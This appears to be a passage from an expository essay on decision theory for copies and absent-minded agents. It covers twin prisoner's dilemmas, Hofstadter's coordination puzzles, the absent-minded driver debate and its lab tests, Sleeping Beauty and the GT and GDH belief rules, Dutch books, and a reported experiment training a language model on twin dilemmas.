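This isn't a problem for exact copies. Two runs of the same code from the same starting state go through the same steps, so any interpretation that fits one also fits the other. It is a problem for near copies. One program might work out its answer while another looks it up in a table, and it is unclear whether the table should change when we imagine the first program answering differently. Even if two programs give the same answer, changing one's answer might not change the other's. An agent that cooperates with CooperateBot gives the same answer as it does, but would have got 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot always cooperates.

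A defender of FDT could accept only translations simple enough to help someone predict one system from the other. This would exclude the far-fetched replicas, but it would also make sameness a matter of degree. FDT would then need a rule for how much of another system's behaviour an agent should treat as depending on its own computation.

### Copies that value each other's payoff

The copies discussed so far have been selfish, but running the same code does not guarantee that. Copies of a trading program have different goals if each maximises the balance of the account it manages, but they share a goal if each maximises their owner's total wealth.

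Suppose each copy values one unit of the other's payoff as much as w units of its own. A copy that cooperates still loses 1 unit, but the 3 units it gives the other copy are now worth 3w to it. When w is above 1/3, cooperating is better whatever the other copy does, and CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend it. If w is 1, each copy values an outcome at the sum of the two payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. The game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. So someone who would cooperate with their own double because they care enough about it can still agree with CDT.

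### When copies need to act differently

Being identical is a disadvantage when the copies have to do different things. Hofstadter gives the example of a friend who shares your taste in music. You are going to one of two concerts and wish your friend would go to the other, so that you could hear about it from someone with your taste. But your friend will choose the same concert as you, for the same reasons.

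In a sharper puzzle of his, 20 people who can't communicate each receive a letter offering a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one person does. Now suppose that the players are copies of one another and that the money goes to a fund they all value equally. Then all that matters to them is that exactly one replies.

If the program is deterministic, either all 20 copies reply or none does, and they never win. If each copy replies with probability p, using its own random draw, the chance that exactly one replies is

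20p(1 − p)¹⁹.

With twenty copies, the chance of winning is about 17 per cent when p is 0.01 and 27 per cent when p is 0.1. It peaks at about 38 per cent when p is 1/20. With more copies, the best chance falls slightly, towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Twenty players with assigned roles would win every time.

Similarity between players can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes another game in which each of 20 people can push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. He worries that a player who wavers slightly will realise that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more, until everyone pushes. But with these prizes, a slight doubt does not justify pushing. If each of the other 19 players independently has a 1 per cent chance of pushing, they all refrain 83 per cent of the time,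 so refraining is worth about $826 on average. Pushing becomes better only when each of the others is more than about 11 per cent likely to push.

### Why the best common policy is an equilibrium

In the shared-prize game, replying with probability 1/20 is the best policy that all the copies can follow together. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because no copy can improve the chance of winning by changing its policy alone. If one copy always replies while the others keep to 1/20, the copies win when none of the others replies, which has probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent. If that copy never replies, they win when exactly one of the other 19 does, which has the same probability.

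Andrew McLennan proved a general version of this in 1998, for games in which all players have the same options and share the same payoff. The argument is short:

1. Take the best common policy, and suppose that one copy could raise the shared payoff by an amount g if it alone switched to something else.
2. Now let every copy make this switch independently with a tiny probability δ. This is also a common policy.
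3. With 20 copies, exactly one switches with probability of about 20δ, which adds about 20δg to the average payoff.
4. Two or more switch with probability of at most 190δ². When δ is small enough, any harm this does is less than the gain in step 3.
5. The new common policy would therefore be better than the best one, which is impossible.

Scott Emmons and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same holds for a common policy that is only locally best, meaning no small change made by all the copies would improve it. This is useful because training by gradient ascent usually finds such policies.

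The theorem means that a CDT agent has no reason to abandon the best common policy if it expects its copies to follow it. But it has no reason to follow the policy either, since replying and not replying are equally good. It should not reply if it thinks the others reply slightly more often than 1 time in 20, and should reply if it thinks they do so slightly less often. In either case, all 20 copies reason the same way, so either none replies or all do, and they win nothing.

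The shared payoff is also essential. In Hofstadter's original puzzle, the prize goes only to the person who replies. If all 20 players reply with probability 1/20, each has a chance of just under 2 per cent of winning. A selfish player who replied for certain while the others kept to 1/20 would raise their own chance to 38 per cent. Replying can never leave a player worse off, so under CDT all 20 should reply, in which case nobody gets anything.

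### Breaking the symmetry

The copies could still do better if several of them changed their policies at once. If one copy always replied and another never did, while the other 18 each still replied with probability 1/20, the chance of success would rise from 37.7 to 39.7 per cent. If one copy always replied and the other 19 never did, it would be 100 per cent. Emmons and colleagues found broad classes of games in which the best common policy is random and several players could gain by changing their policies together in different ways.

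The copies can take on different roles only if something differs between them. A serial number is enough, since the program can include the instruction "reply if your number is 1". Communication alone wouldn't let them do this, because deterministic copies in identical situations would send the same messages at the same time, and each could work out what it was about to receive.

Communication helps if the copies can also make independent random draws. Each copy could toss a coin 20 times, write the results as a binary number and send it to the others, and the copy with the lowest number would reply. With 20 copies, the chance that any two get the same number is below 0.02 per cent. Ordinary software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so copies with the same starting value would all get the same numbers and their draws would not be independent.

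In the Prisoner's Dilemma, labeling the copies can be a disadvantage. A program that receives a serial number could cooperate as number 1 and defect as number 2, so the copies no longer have to make the same choice. A designer who wants copies to cooperate and also divide up work has to let them use their labels to divide the work but not to decide whether to cooperate.

### Training a language model against itself

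Companies can run many instances of the same language model, and these may learn during training how to treat each other. In 2026, researchers posted an informal experiment in which they trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on twin dilemmas to see whether this would also change what the model says about decision theory.

Thirty-two prompts described situations such as two market stalls setting prices or two boats fishing the same lake. The other player was always another instance with the same weights and prompt. Two cooperators got a payoff of 1 each, two defectors got 0 each, and a lone cooperator got −1. A lone defector got 2 in some prompts and 10 in others. No prompt contained words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

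At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt in the batch 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose nine tenths of the answers cooperate and a lone defector gets 2. In a large group, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 and a defecting one 1.8. Defecting answers always score higher, so training favours them, although the model does worse as they become more common. Like CDT, this method compares two answers while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

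*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about learning methods that estimate the value of each action. When rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, such methods can settle only on the kind of policy that CDT recommends, provided they explore enough. But a reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that such effects require independent random draws. If the trainers fixed the randomness so that both copies always acted alike, cooperating answers would score higher.

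After the 70 steps of training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also gave it 130 questions on which an answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. On 24 questions its answer moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way. Before training, it never said in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times.

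This is one informal result, for one model, in a setting that the researchers designed to make the effect easy to observe. They do not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where few tasks resemble a twin dilemma so closely. The best policy for the copies also varied between prompts. When a lone defector gets 10, copies that randomize independently with the same probability do better by sometimes defecting than by always cooperating. If each cooperates with probability p, its expected payoff is 9p − 8p², which is greatest at p = 9/16. Each copy would then get about 2.5, compared with 1 if both always cooperated and 0 if both always defected.

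## The absent-minded driver

Two copies of a program choose alike because they run the same code. An agent that forgets its past choices can similarly make matching decisions at different times. According to LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma*, the driver's two decisions match only because his memory is imperfect, and no one else is predicting him.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's original example, the road has two junctions. A man in a bar late at night plans his drive home. Turning off at the first junction takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and turning off at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. As on the three-exit road, he can't tell the junctions apart and knows he won't remember passing one. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out any outside aid, such as a note on the dashboard.

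### The best plan

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at any junction he reaches, making a fresh random draw each time.

| Where he ends up | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 1 − p | 0 |
| Home | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel | p² | 1 |

His ex ante payoff is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff changes at the rate 4 − 6p, so it is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Without randomising, the best he can do is always continue, which earns 1. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction would earn him 1.25 on average.

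Randomising helps the driver but not a lone agent with perfect recall, which meets each information set at most once in any course of events. If the rest of that agent's policy stays the same, its expected payoff is an average of what its options at a given set would earn, weighted by how likely it is to choose each. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the agent loses nothing by always choosing the best option. The driver, however, has to continue and then exit at the same information set to get home. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is zero unless he randomises.

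Isbell showed in 1957 that an agent with imperfect recall can strictly gain by randomising only if it is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein add the converse that, in any decision problem with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. For example, the payoff can be 1 for an outcome that requires different actions at the same information set, and 0 for every other outcome.

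### The apparent paradox

If the driver cannot randomise, he plans in the bar to continue. He then reaches a junction, as he knew he would. Since he always continues, he passes both junctions on every trip, and it seems reasonable to think he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting then looks worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he wants to exit, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he could not have got past the first junction, so he must be there now and should continue, which brings back the argument for exiting.

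Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let α be the driver's probability of being at the first junction. If he now chooses p afresh and expects to use it at any later junction too, his expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The second bracket is what he gets from the second junction onwards, 4 if he exits and 1 if he continues. The expression is greatest at

p = (7α − 3)/(6α),

or at 0 if this is negative. It gives the planned value of 2/3 only if α = 1, that is, if the driver is certain that he has not passed a junction yet.

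He has no reason to be so certain. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he reaches the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times, so 3/5 of his junction visits are to the first. With α = 3/5, the best p is (4.2 − 3)/3.6 = 1/3. Switching to p = 1/3 appears to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan.

Yet a driver who always switched to continuing with probability 1/3 would earn 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 ex ante, less than the 4/3 he planned for. His belief would also be out of date, because with p = 1/3 he reaches the second junction on only a third of his trips. Updating α to 3/4 makes the best p 1/2. If he keeps correcting himself, he approaches p = 4/9, the only value that is best given the belief it leads to. With this policy he exits at each junction with probability 5/9 and earns about 1.19 ex ante.

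The driver's change of plan does not depend on α being 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides each trip's initial probability equally among the junctions on it. At p = 2/3, this rule gives α = 2/3, and the driver would switch to p = 5/12.

In their view, two principles conflict here. One is that an agent doesn't need to reconsider an optimal plan unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always do what maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs.

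### Deciding at one junction only

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this leads to any inconsistency. Their answer rests on two assumptions, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. The first is that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there. The second is that he would follow the same reasoning at the other junction, and knows this.

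So the driver should take his conduct at the other junction as given. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, and believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first junction. His two options are then worth

- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 6/5 + 2/5 = 8/5.

Exiting and continuing have equal expected payoffs, so he can't gain by departing from the plan. In the calculation that favoured p = 1/3, he could change his behaviour at both junctions at once.

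The equality follows from the plan being optimal. If the driver keeps to the plan at the other junction, continuing rather than exiting gains him 2 at the first junction and loses him 3 at the second. He always reaches the first but reaches the second only two thirds of the time, so ex ante the gain and loss cancel: 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0. If they didn't, a slightly different p would have been a better plan. On the road, his beliefs give the two junctions the same relative weights, 1 to 2/3, so they cancel there too. Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper contains a general proof that every optimal policy passes this test. The result resembles the theorem that the best common policy for copies with a shared payoff is an equilibrium.

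A policy can pass the test without being optimal. Suppose someone chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. She earns 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and 0 otherwise. If she expects to go left on the other occasion, going left now is best, so going left both times passes the test even though it earns less than going right both times. Aumann and colleagues accept this, and say that an agent who forgets can coordinate its choices only at the planning stage.

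The answer also depends on whether the driver can randomise. Suppose he can't. If he has planned to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction. Exiting is then worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if he holds his choice at the other junction fixed at "continue". If he has planned to exit, he knows he is at the first junction, and continuing once would get him home. So neither plan passes the test. Aumann and colleagues suggested that this case was not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest there, and see no reason why a rational agent must have a randomising device.

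### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

Oddly, even if the driver keeps to his plan, he expects 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at a junction. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair payment for giving up the trip, but at the first junction he would refuse the same amount, even though he was certain to get there.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this using a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of two junctions, the car exits or continues with probability 1/2, and the passenger can't tell the junctions apart. Before the trip and at each junction, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car continues past both.

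Before he sets off, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both junctions, so the ticket is worth $25 and he should refuse it. When he is at a junction, he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second. The chance of passing both is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the ticket is worth about $33 and he should buy it. He has learned nothing on the way, and he knew at the start that he would reach a junction and want the ticket, so it is unclear why he should refuse it at the start.

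The reason is that buying at a junction means buying at every junction he reaches. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning ones. On average he gains

1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5.

A ticket bought at the start or at the first junction is a bad bet, but one bought at the second junction is a good bet. So even before he sets out, he should plan to refuse the offer at the start and buy at every junction. This plan stays the same even though his probabilities change without new information.

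Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, reaches a similar diagnosis by a somewhat different analysis. The driver values his policy differently on the road because he learns that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected them to. Rabinowicz argues that this only seems to give the driver a reason to abandon the policy.

### Gilboa's two agents

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, holds that one can and should describe decision problems so that no course of events passes through the same information set twice. He therefore replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoff. Each agent is equally likely to act first, neither knows whether it acts first, and each takes the other's policy as given.

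Suppose the other agent continues with probability q. An agent that exits gets 0 if it is first. If it is second, the team gets 4 provided the other agent continued, and 0 otherwise. Exiting is therefore worth 2q on average. Continuing is worth

1/2 × (4(1 − q) + q) + 1/2 × q = 2 − q.

The two options have equal value at q = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same policy is the driver's best plan. That value is 4/3, the same as the plan's value in the bar, because each of Gilboa's agents accounts for the possibility that the other exits before it can act.

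But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the continuing agent acts first and the team gets home, so the average payoff is 2. No policy achieves this for the original driver, who would have to behave differently at junctions he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein cite this equilibrium as an objection to Gilboa. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive as two selves, each treating the other's choice as fixed, and they object that his description by definition removes the driver's control over the later junction.

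The description fits an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times, which is how Isbell had thought of the decision maker. For example, an employee who doesn't know whether a colleague has already dealt with a request controls only one decision. It is less clear whether a forgetful individual resembles such a team.

### Piccione and Rubinstein's reply

Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that adding a specific assumption about what the driver controls removes the paradox, and they pointed out that their critics had added different ones. Halpern, for instance, assumed that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first junction. That makes α equal to 1, so the best p is again 2/3. One defense of this assumption is that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first junction. Piccione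 and Rubinstein ask why, in that case, he should infer nothing about where he is when he finds that he does *not* want to change it.

Aumann and colleagues had dismissed the idea that the driver, at one junction, can control his choice at the other as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what mysterious process would convince the driver that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist might ask a similar question of someone who defects against a copy of themselves.

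They also describe a variant in which the driver really can control what happens later. At each junction he runs a program that computes his probability of continuing and then offers him a choice. If he types Y, it carries out its own answer. If he types N, it erases itself and installs a program that automatically continues with a different stated probability at every junction he reaches. Intuitively, a rational driver who trusts his program should always type Y. But suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, his expected payoffs are the same as before, 1.6 for Y and 1.8 for N.

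The intuition may be what is wrong here, because the offer gives the driver a new way to coordinate his choices. Suppose he types N with probability e whenever he is asked. Typing N at the first junction makes the trip worth 1. If he types Y there, he reaches the second junction with probability 2/3, where typing N is worth 3 and typing Y is worth 2. His ex ante payoff is

e + (1 − e) × 2/3 × (3e + 2(1 − e)) = 4/3 + e/3 − 2e²/3.

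This is greatest at e = 1/4, where it is 1.375, slightly more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. So he was right to consider typing N, but he should not type it every time. If he cannot randomise between the two keys, always typing Y is the best plan in advance, but typing N still looks better at the junction. This is the same conflict that the driver faces when he can only exit or continue.

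### What remains in dispute

Most of the participants recommend the same plan, which is to exit with probability 1/3. Gilboa, Halpern, Pierpaolo Battigalli, and Aumann and colleagues all arrive at it, and Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the best ex ante policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". However, Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman give arguments that a different policy is reasonable. Lipman also denies that there is a single correct way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree.

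The main disagreement is about what the driver is choosing when he stands at a junction. The best plan is still optimal if he is choosing only his present action, but not if he is choosing a rule for every junction and also uses the belief of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both ways of reasoning but think neither is always valid. They suggest that one might instead give up maximising expected payoff in such cases. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first. There is also disagreement about how likely he should think it is that he is at each junction, and the question of which beliefs suit which rule of choice arises for forgetful agents in general.

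Aumann and colleagues' answer shows that a driver who can randomise need not abandon his plan, but it does less to explain why he should follow it. At p = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so exiting for certain looks as good to him as exiting a third of the time, although a driver who always exited would get 0.

### Testing drivers in the laboratory

*Absent-Minded Drivers in the Lab* (Huck and Müller, 2002) reports the first experiment. *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) says that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller thought the direct way to test absentmindedness would be to drug participants, but they tested Gilboa's version instead. Two people shared a payoff, and each decided at one junction without knowing which. When the pairs changed from round to round, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both randomise. When the same two people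 kept playing together, they settled into one exiting and the other continuing. Nobody forgot anything, and the experiment had no planning stage, so it couldn't show whether people abandon their plans.

Deck and Sarangi made people forget by dividing their attention. They recruited 54 University of Arkansas undergraduates in busy places such as the student union and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 periods, a participant had five seconds to choose "exit" or "stay" on a small road map and to match a letter for 10 cents. Each map appeared twice, and the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later memory test, participants identified an average of 7.53 of 14 maps correctly, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

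Finally, they made plans for four of the maps, choosing one action that would apply at both exits. On a map with payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, 54 per cent planned to stay but had taken the first exit when they played it. On a similar map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, 57 per cent did the same.

These gaps are weak evidence of the paradox. *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2014) points out that participants could vary their choices between the two appearances of a map, but not in their plans. In theory, the best policy differs between these two situations. With payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, the best single action is to stay, but someone who can draw afresh each time should exit with probability 1/3. Participants also exited too often where there was no conflict. With payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, staying is best at both stages, yet 64 per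 cent took the first exit.

Levati and colleagues therefore let their participants, 144 undergraduates in Jena, Germany, randomise at both stages. For each map, participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each junction. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for both junctions. In the acting stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and they filled an urn each time. They had no time limit, but there were many maps, and the same payoffs appeared on four background colours to make them harder to remember.

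In half the sessions, the urn from a map's first appearance applied to the first junction. In the others, the computer assigned the two urns to the junctions at random, so even participants who remembered everything could not tell which junction a choice was for. Half the participants in each group also had to guess which junction they were at. One set of payoffs, 0, 40 and 10, was ten times those in the original problem. The table shows the average percentage of "continue" balls for these payoffs. The best plan is to make about 67 per cent of the balls "continue".

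| Assignment of the two urns | Asked to guess the junction | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of appearance | No | 76.6 | 53.4 |
| In order of appearance | Yes | 78.0 | 44.4 |
| At random | No | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| At random | Yes | 74.1 | 69.4 |

Participants were more willing to exit when acting than when planning, in all four versions and for all ten sets of payoffs that create the conflict. Of these 40 differences, 37 were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. Averaged over the ten sets, the chance of continuing when acting was 69 per cent of the planned chance when the urns applied in order, and 85 per cent when the assignment was random.

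Part of the larger gap arose because the urns applied in order. A map that came up late was more likely to be on its second appearance, so it made sense to continue early in the session and exit later, and participants did shift in that direction. Random assignment removes this reason to shift, and the gap that remains is much smaller than the paradox would suggest. For the payoffs in the table, someone who reasoned as the driver does when he abandons his plan would put in only about 33 "continue" balls.

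Levati and colleagues suggest that people who have forgotten where they are sometimes reason differently, acting as if they knew. Because junctions were assigned at random, a guess about the junction was no better than a coin toss. Yet for the same payoffs, people put in about 75 "continue" balls when they guessed the first junction and 59 when they guessed the second. On a map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, the best policy is to exit, both when planning and when acting. Participants planned to continue only 2 per cent of the time, but this rose to 23 per cent when they acted. Continuing would be right for someone who knew they were at the second junction.

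## Which beliefs go with which decision rule

To compare exiting with continuing, the driver needed a probability that he was at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein considered two ways to calculate it. Philosophers have mostly debated these two methods using another story, in which the agent has nothing to decide.

### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads (her *credence* in heads)?

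Elga (2000) sets out two answers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. One is 1/2, because Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein had already discussed the example without choosing between the answers.

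Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on bets:

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. So "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" are equally likely.
2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the toss of a fair coin would still lie ahead. So "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" are equally likely.
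3. All three cases are therefore equally likely, and only one of them involves heads.

On Elga's view, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, but she is certain that it will rationally fall to 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn nothing she does not already expect. Elga accepts this odd consequence. David Lewis replied in 2001 that her credence should stay at 1/2 because she gets no new evidence about the coin.

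### The two formulas

*Generalized thirding* (GT) extends the answer 1/3 to any decision tree. Let P(h) be the probability, judged from the outset, that the agent reaches decision point h. Let F be the sum of these probabilities over all the points in an information set, which is the number of times the agent can expect to visit the set. On finding itself there, the agent believes that it is at h with probability

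P(h) / F.

*Generalized double halving* (GDH) assigns probabilities to whole courses of events. Let P(z) be the initial probability of a course of events z, and let R be the probability of reaching the information set at least once. On finding itself there, the agent believes that z is the actual course of events with probability

P(z) / R

if z passes through the set, and 0 if it does not. A course of events that visits the set ten times gets no more weight than one that visits it once. To judge where it is within z, the agent divides this probability equally among the points of the set that lie on z.

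Beauty can expect 1.5 wakings, so under GT her credence in heads is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. She is certain to wake at least once, so under GDH her credence is 0.5/1 = 1/2.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GT** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **GDH** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The word "double" refers to Beauty's credence in heads being 1/2 both before and after the researchers tell her that it is Monday. GDH starts again from the initial probabilities, and the news rules out neither course of events because both include a Monday waking. Lewis would instead rule out the third column and rescale the other two, which raises her credence in heads to 2/3.

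Without absentmindedness, no course of events passes through the information set twice, so F equals R and the two formulas give the same probabilities.

### One ticket and four kinds of agent

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay c for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses c on heads and gains 2(1 − c) on tails, because she then buys two tickets. Ex ante, always buying is worth

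0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3.

A CDT agent who wakes and is offered a ticket counts only that ticket, because buying it doesn't cause any other purchase. An EDT agent expects to make the same choice at every waking, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails. Either agent could hold either set of beliefs.

| Decision theory | Beliefs | Value of buying | Buys up to |
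|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | GT | 2/3 − c | 2/3 |
| EDT | GDH | 1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × 2(1 − c) | 2/3 |
| EDT | GT | 1/3 × (−c) + 2/3 × 2(1 − c) | 4/5 |
| CDT | GDH | 1/2 − c | 1/2 |

The gain on tails has to count twice, because there are two tickets. GT does this by giving tails twice the weight of heads, and EDT does it by including the other purchase. An agent who combines EDT with GT therefore counts the gain four times, and at a price of 0.75 she buys, although this loses her 0.125 on average. An agent who combines CDT with GDH counts it only once, and at a price of 0.60 she refuses, although always buying would earn her 0.10 on average.

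### Bets that lose whatever happens

Philosophers found these mismatches by looking for *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. A Dutch book is fair only if it doesn't exploit the agent's ignorance of what the bookmaker will offer.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described a Dutch book against a Beauty who answers 1/2. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty and takes the same drug, so he never knows more than she does. For example, suppose that on Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins her 0.70 on tails and loses her 0.70 on heads. At each waking, the bookmaker offers her 0.60 for a promise to pay him 1 if the coin landed tails. She thinks the promise costs her 0.50 on average, so she sells it.

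Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out that this works only if Beauty follows CDT. If she follows EDT with a credence of 1/2 in heads, she refuses to sell, because selling brings in 0.60 on heads but loses 0.80 on tails. Briggs then found a Dutch book against an EDT agent whose credence in heads is 1/3. In a version with the ticket, she bets 0.625 on heads at even odds on Sunday, then buys the ticket at 0.75 whenever she wakes.

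| Agent | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with credence 1/2 | −0.70 + 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.70 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.10 |
| EDT with credence 1/3 | 0.625 − 0.75 = −0.125 | −0.625 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.125 |

(A bookmaker would add a tiny sum to the Sunday bets, so that Beauty strictly prefers to accept them.)

Briggs also proved that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books, assuming that Beauty bets the same way in situations she can't tell apart and that her bets are no evidence about the coin.

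Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against anyone who answers 1/3, with one bet on Sunday and one on Monday. Hitchcock objected that it depends on deception. If Beauty knows that the second bet is offered only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, and she declines the bet.

Kai Draper and Joel Pust avoided this problem in 2008 by having the bookmaker tell Beauty that it is Monday. Their argument targets Lewis's version of the answer 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. On Monday, her credence in heads is 2/3, so she pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. She has paid 1.10 in total and gets back 1 however the coin lands. She takes this loss even if she follows EDT, because there is only one Monday. She avoids it under GDH, which keeps her credence in heads at 1/2.

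### Why the best policy passes both tests

Oesterheld and Conitzer built on Piccione and Rubinstein's work to generalise the two successful combinations in a 2022 working paper. Tewolde and colleagues give proofs. A policy is an *equilibrium* for one of these combinations if an agent who follows the policy and reasons with that combination never finds a reason to depart from it.

- **CDT with GT.** At every information set the agent may reach, each action that the policy sometimes takes must be at least as good as every other. The agent holds its policy fixed at all other decision points, including those in the same set.
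- **EDT with GDH.** At every such set, no other rule, random or not, may be better. The agent assumes that it uses the new rule throughout the set, and holds its policy fixed only at the other sets.

Every ex ante optimal policy passes the second test, and every policy that passes the second test also passes the first. A lone agent always has an ex ante optimal policy, so both kinds of equilibrium always exist for it.

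Under EDT with GDH, the agent's choices at an information set cannot change the probability R of reaching it, because the agent first arrives before making any of them. The expected payoff on arrival is the part of the ex ante payoff that comes from courses of events through the set, divided by R. The rest of the ex ante payoff comes from courses of events that miss the set, so it does not depend on the choice either. The rule for choosing at the set that maximizes the expected payoff on arrival therefore also maximizes the ex ante payoff, given the rest of the policy.

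For CDT with GT, the reason is the same as for copies that share a payoff: no small change can improve the best policy. If the agent shifts a small probability δ from action b to action a at every point in an information set, its ex ante payoff changes by about

δ × F × (value of a − value of b),

where the values are those that CDT with GT assigns. An action that an optimal policy sometimes takes therefore can't be worse than any other. For Beauty's ticket the formula happens to be exact even for a complete switch from never buying to always buying, since 1.5 × (2/3 − c) is 1 − 1.5c.

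The EDT agent must recalculate its beliefs for each rule it considers, because the rule affects which courses of events are likely. The driver who moved from 2/3 to 5/12 started with the beliefs GDH gives under his old plan, but did not recalculate them as he varied the plan. If he recalculates them for each p, his expected payoff at a junction is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and he keeps to 2/3. The method also handles the case that Piccione and Rubinstein found most troubling, where the driver cannot randomise. He compares always continuing, worth 1, with always exiting, worth 0, and continues as planned.

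### Equilibria that are not optimal

A policy can pass either test without being optimal. Take the earlier game of two forgotten choices, with A for left and B for right, so that A both times earns 1, B both times earns 2, and anything else earns 0. If the agent chooses B with probability b each time, its ex ante payoff is

(1 − b)² + 2b² = 1 − 2b + 3b².

Under CDT with GT, A is worth 1 − b and B is worth 2b, so an agent that always chooses A stays there, as before. An agent at b = 1/3 also stays, because both actions are worth 2/3, even though this is the worst possible value of b. The test depends only on the rate at which the expected payoff changes with a small shift in b, and that rate is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

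Under EDT with GDH, the agent expects to choose the same way both times. It compares 1 with 2 and moves to B.

Tewolde and colleagues note that EDT with GDH always finds an optimal policy when there is only one information set. But the agent must consider rules that randomize between actions as well as single actions. A driver who always continues, and compares continuing only with exiting, would never discover that randomizing between the two is better.

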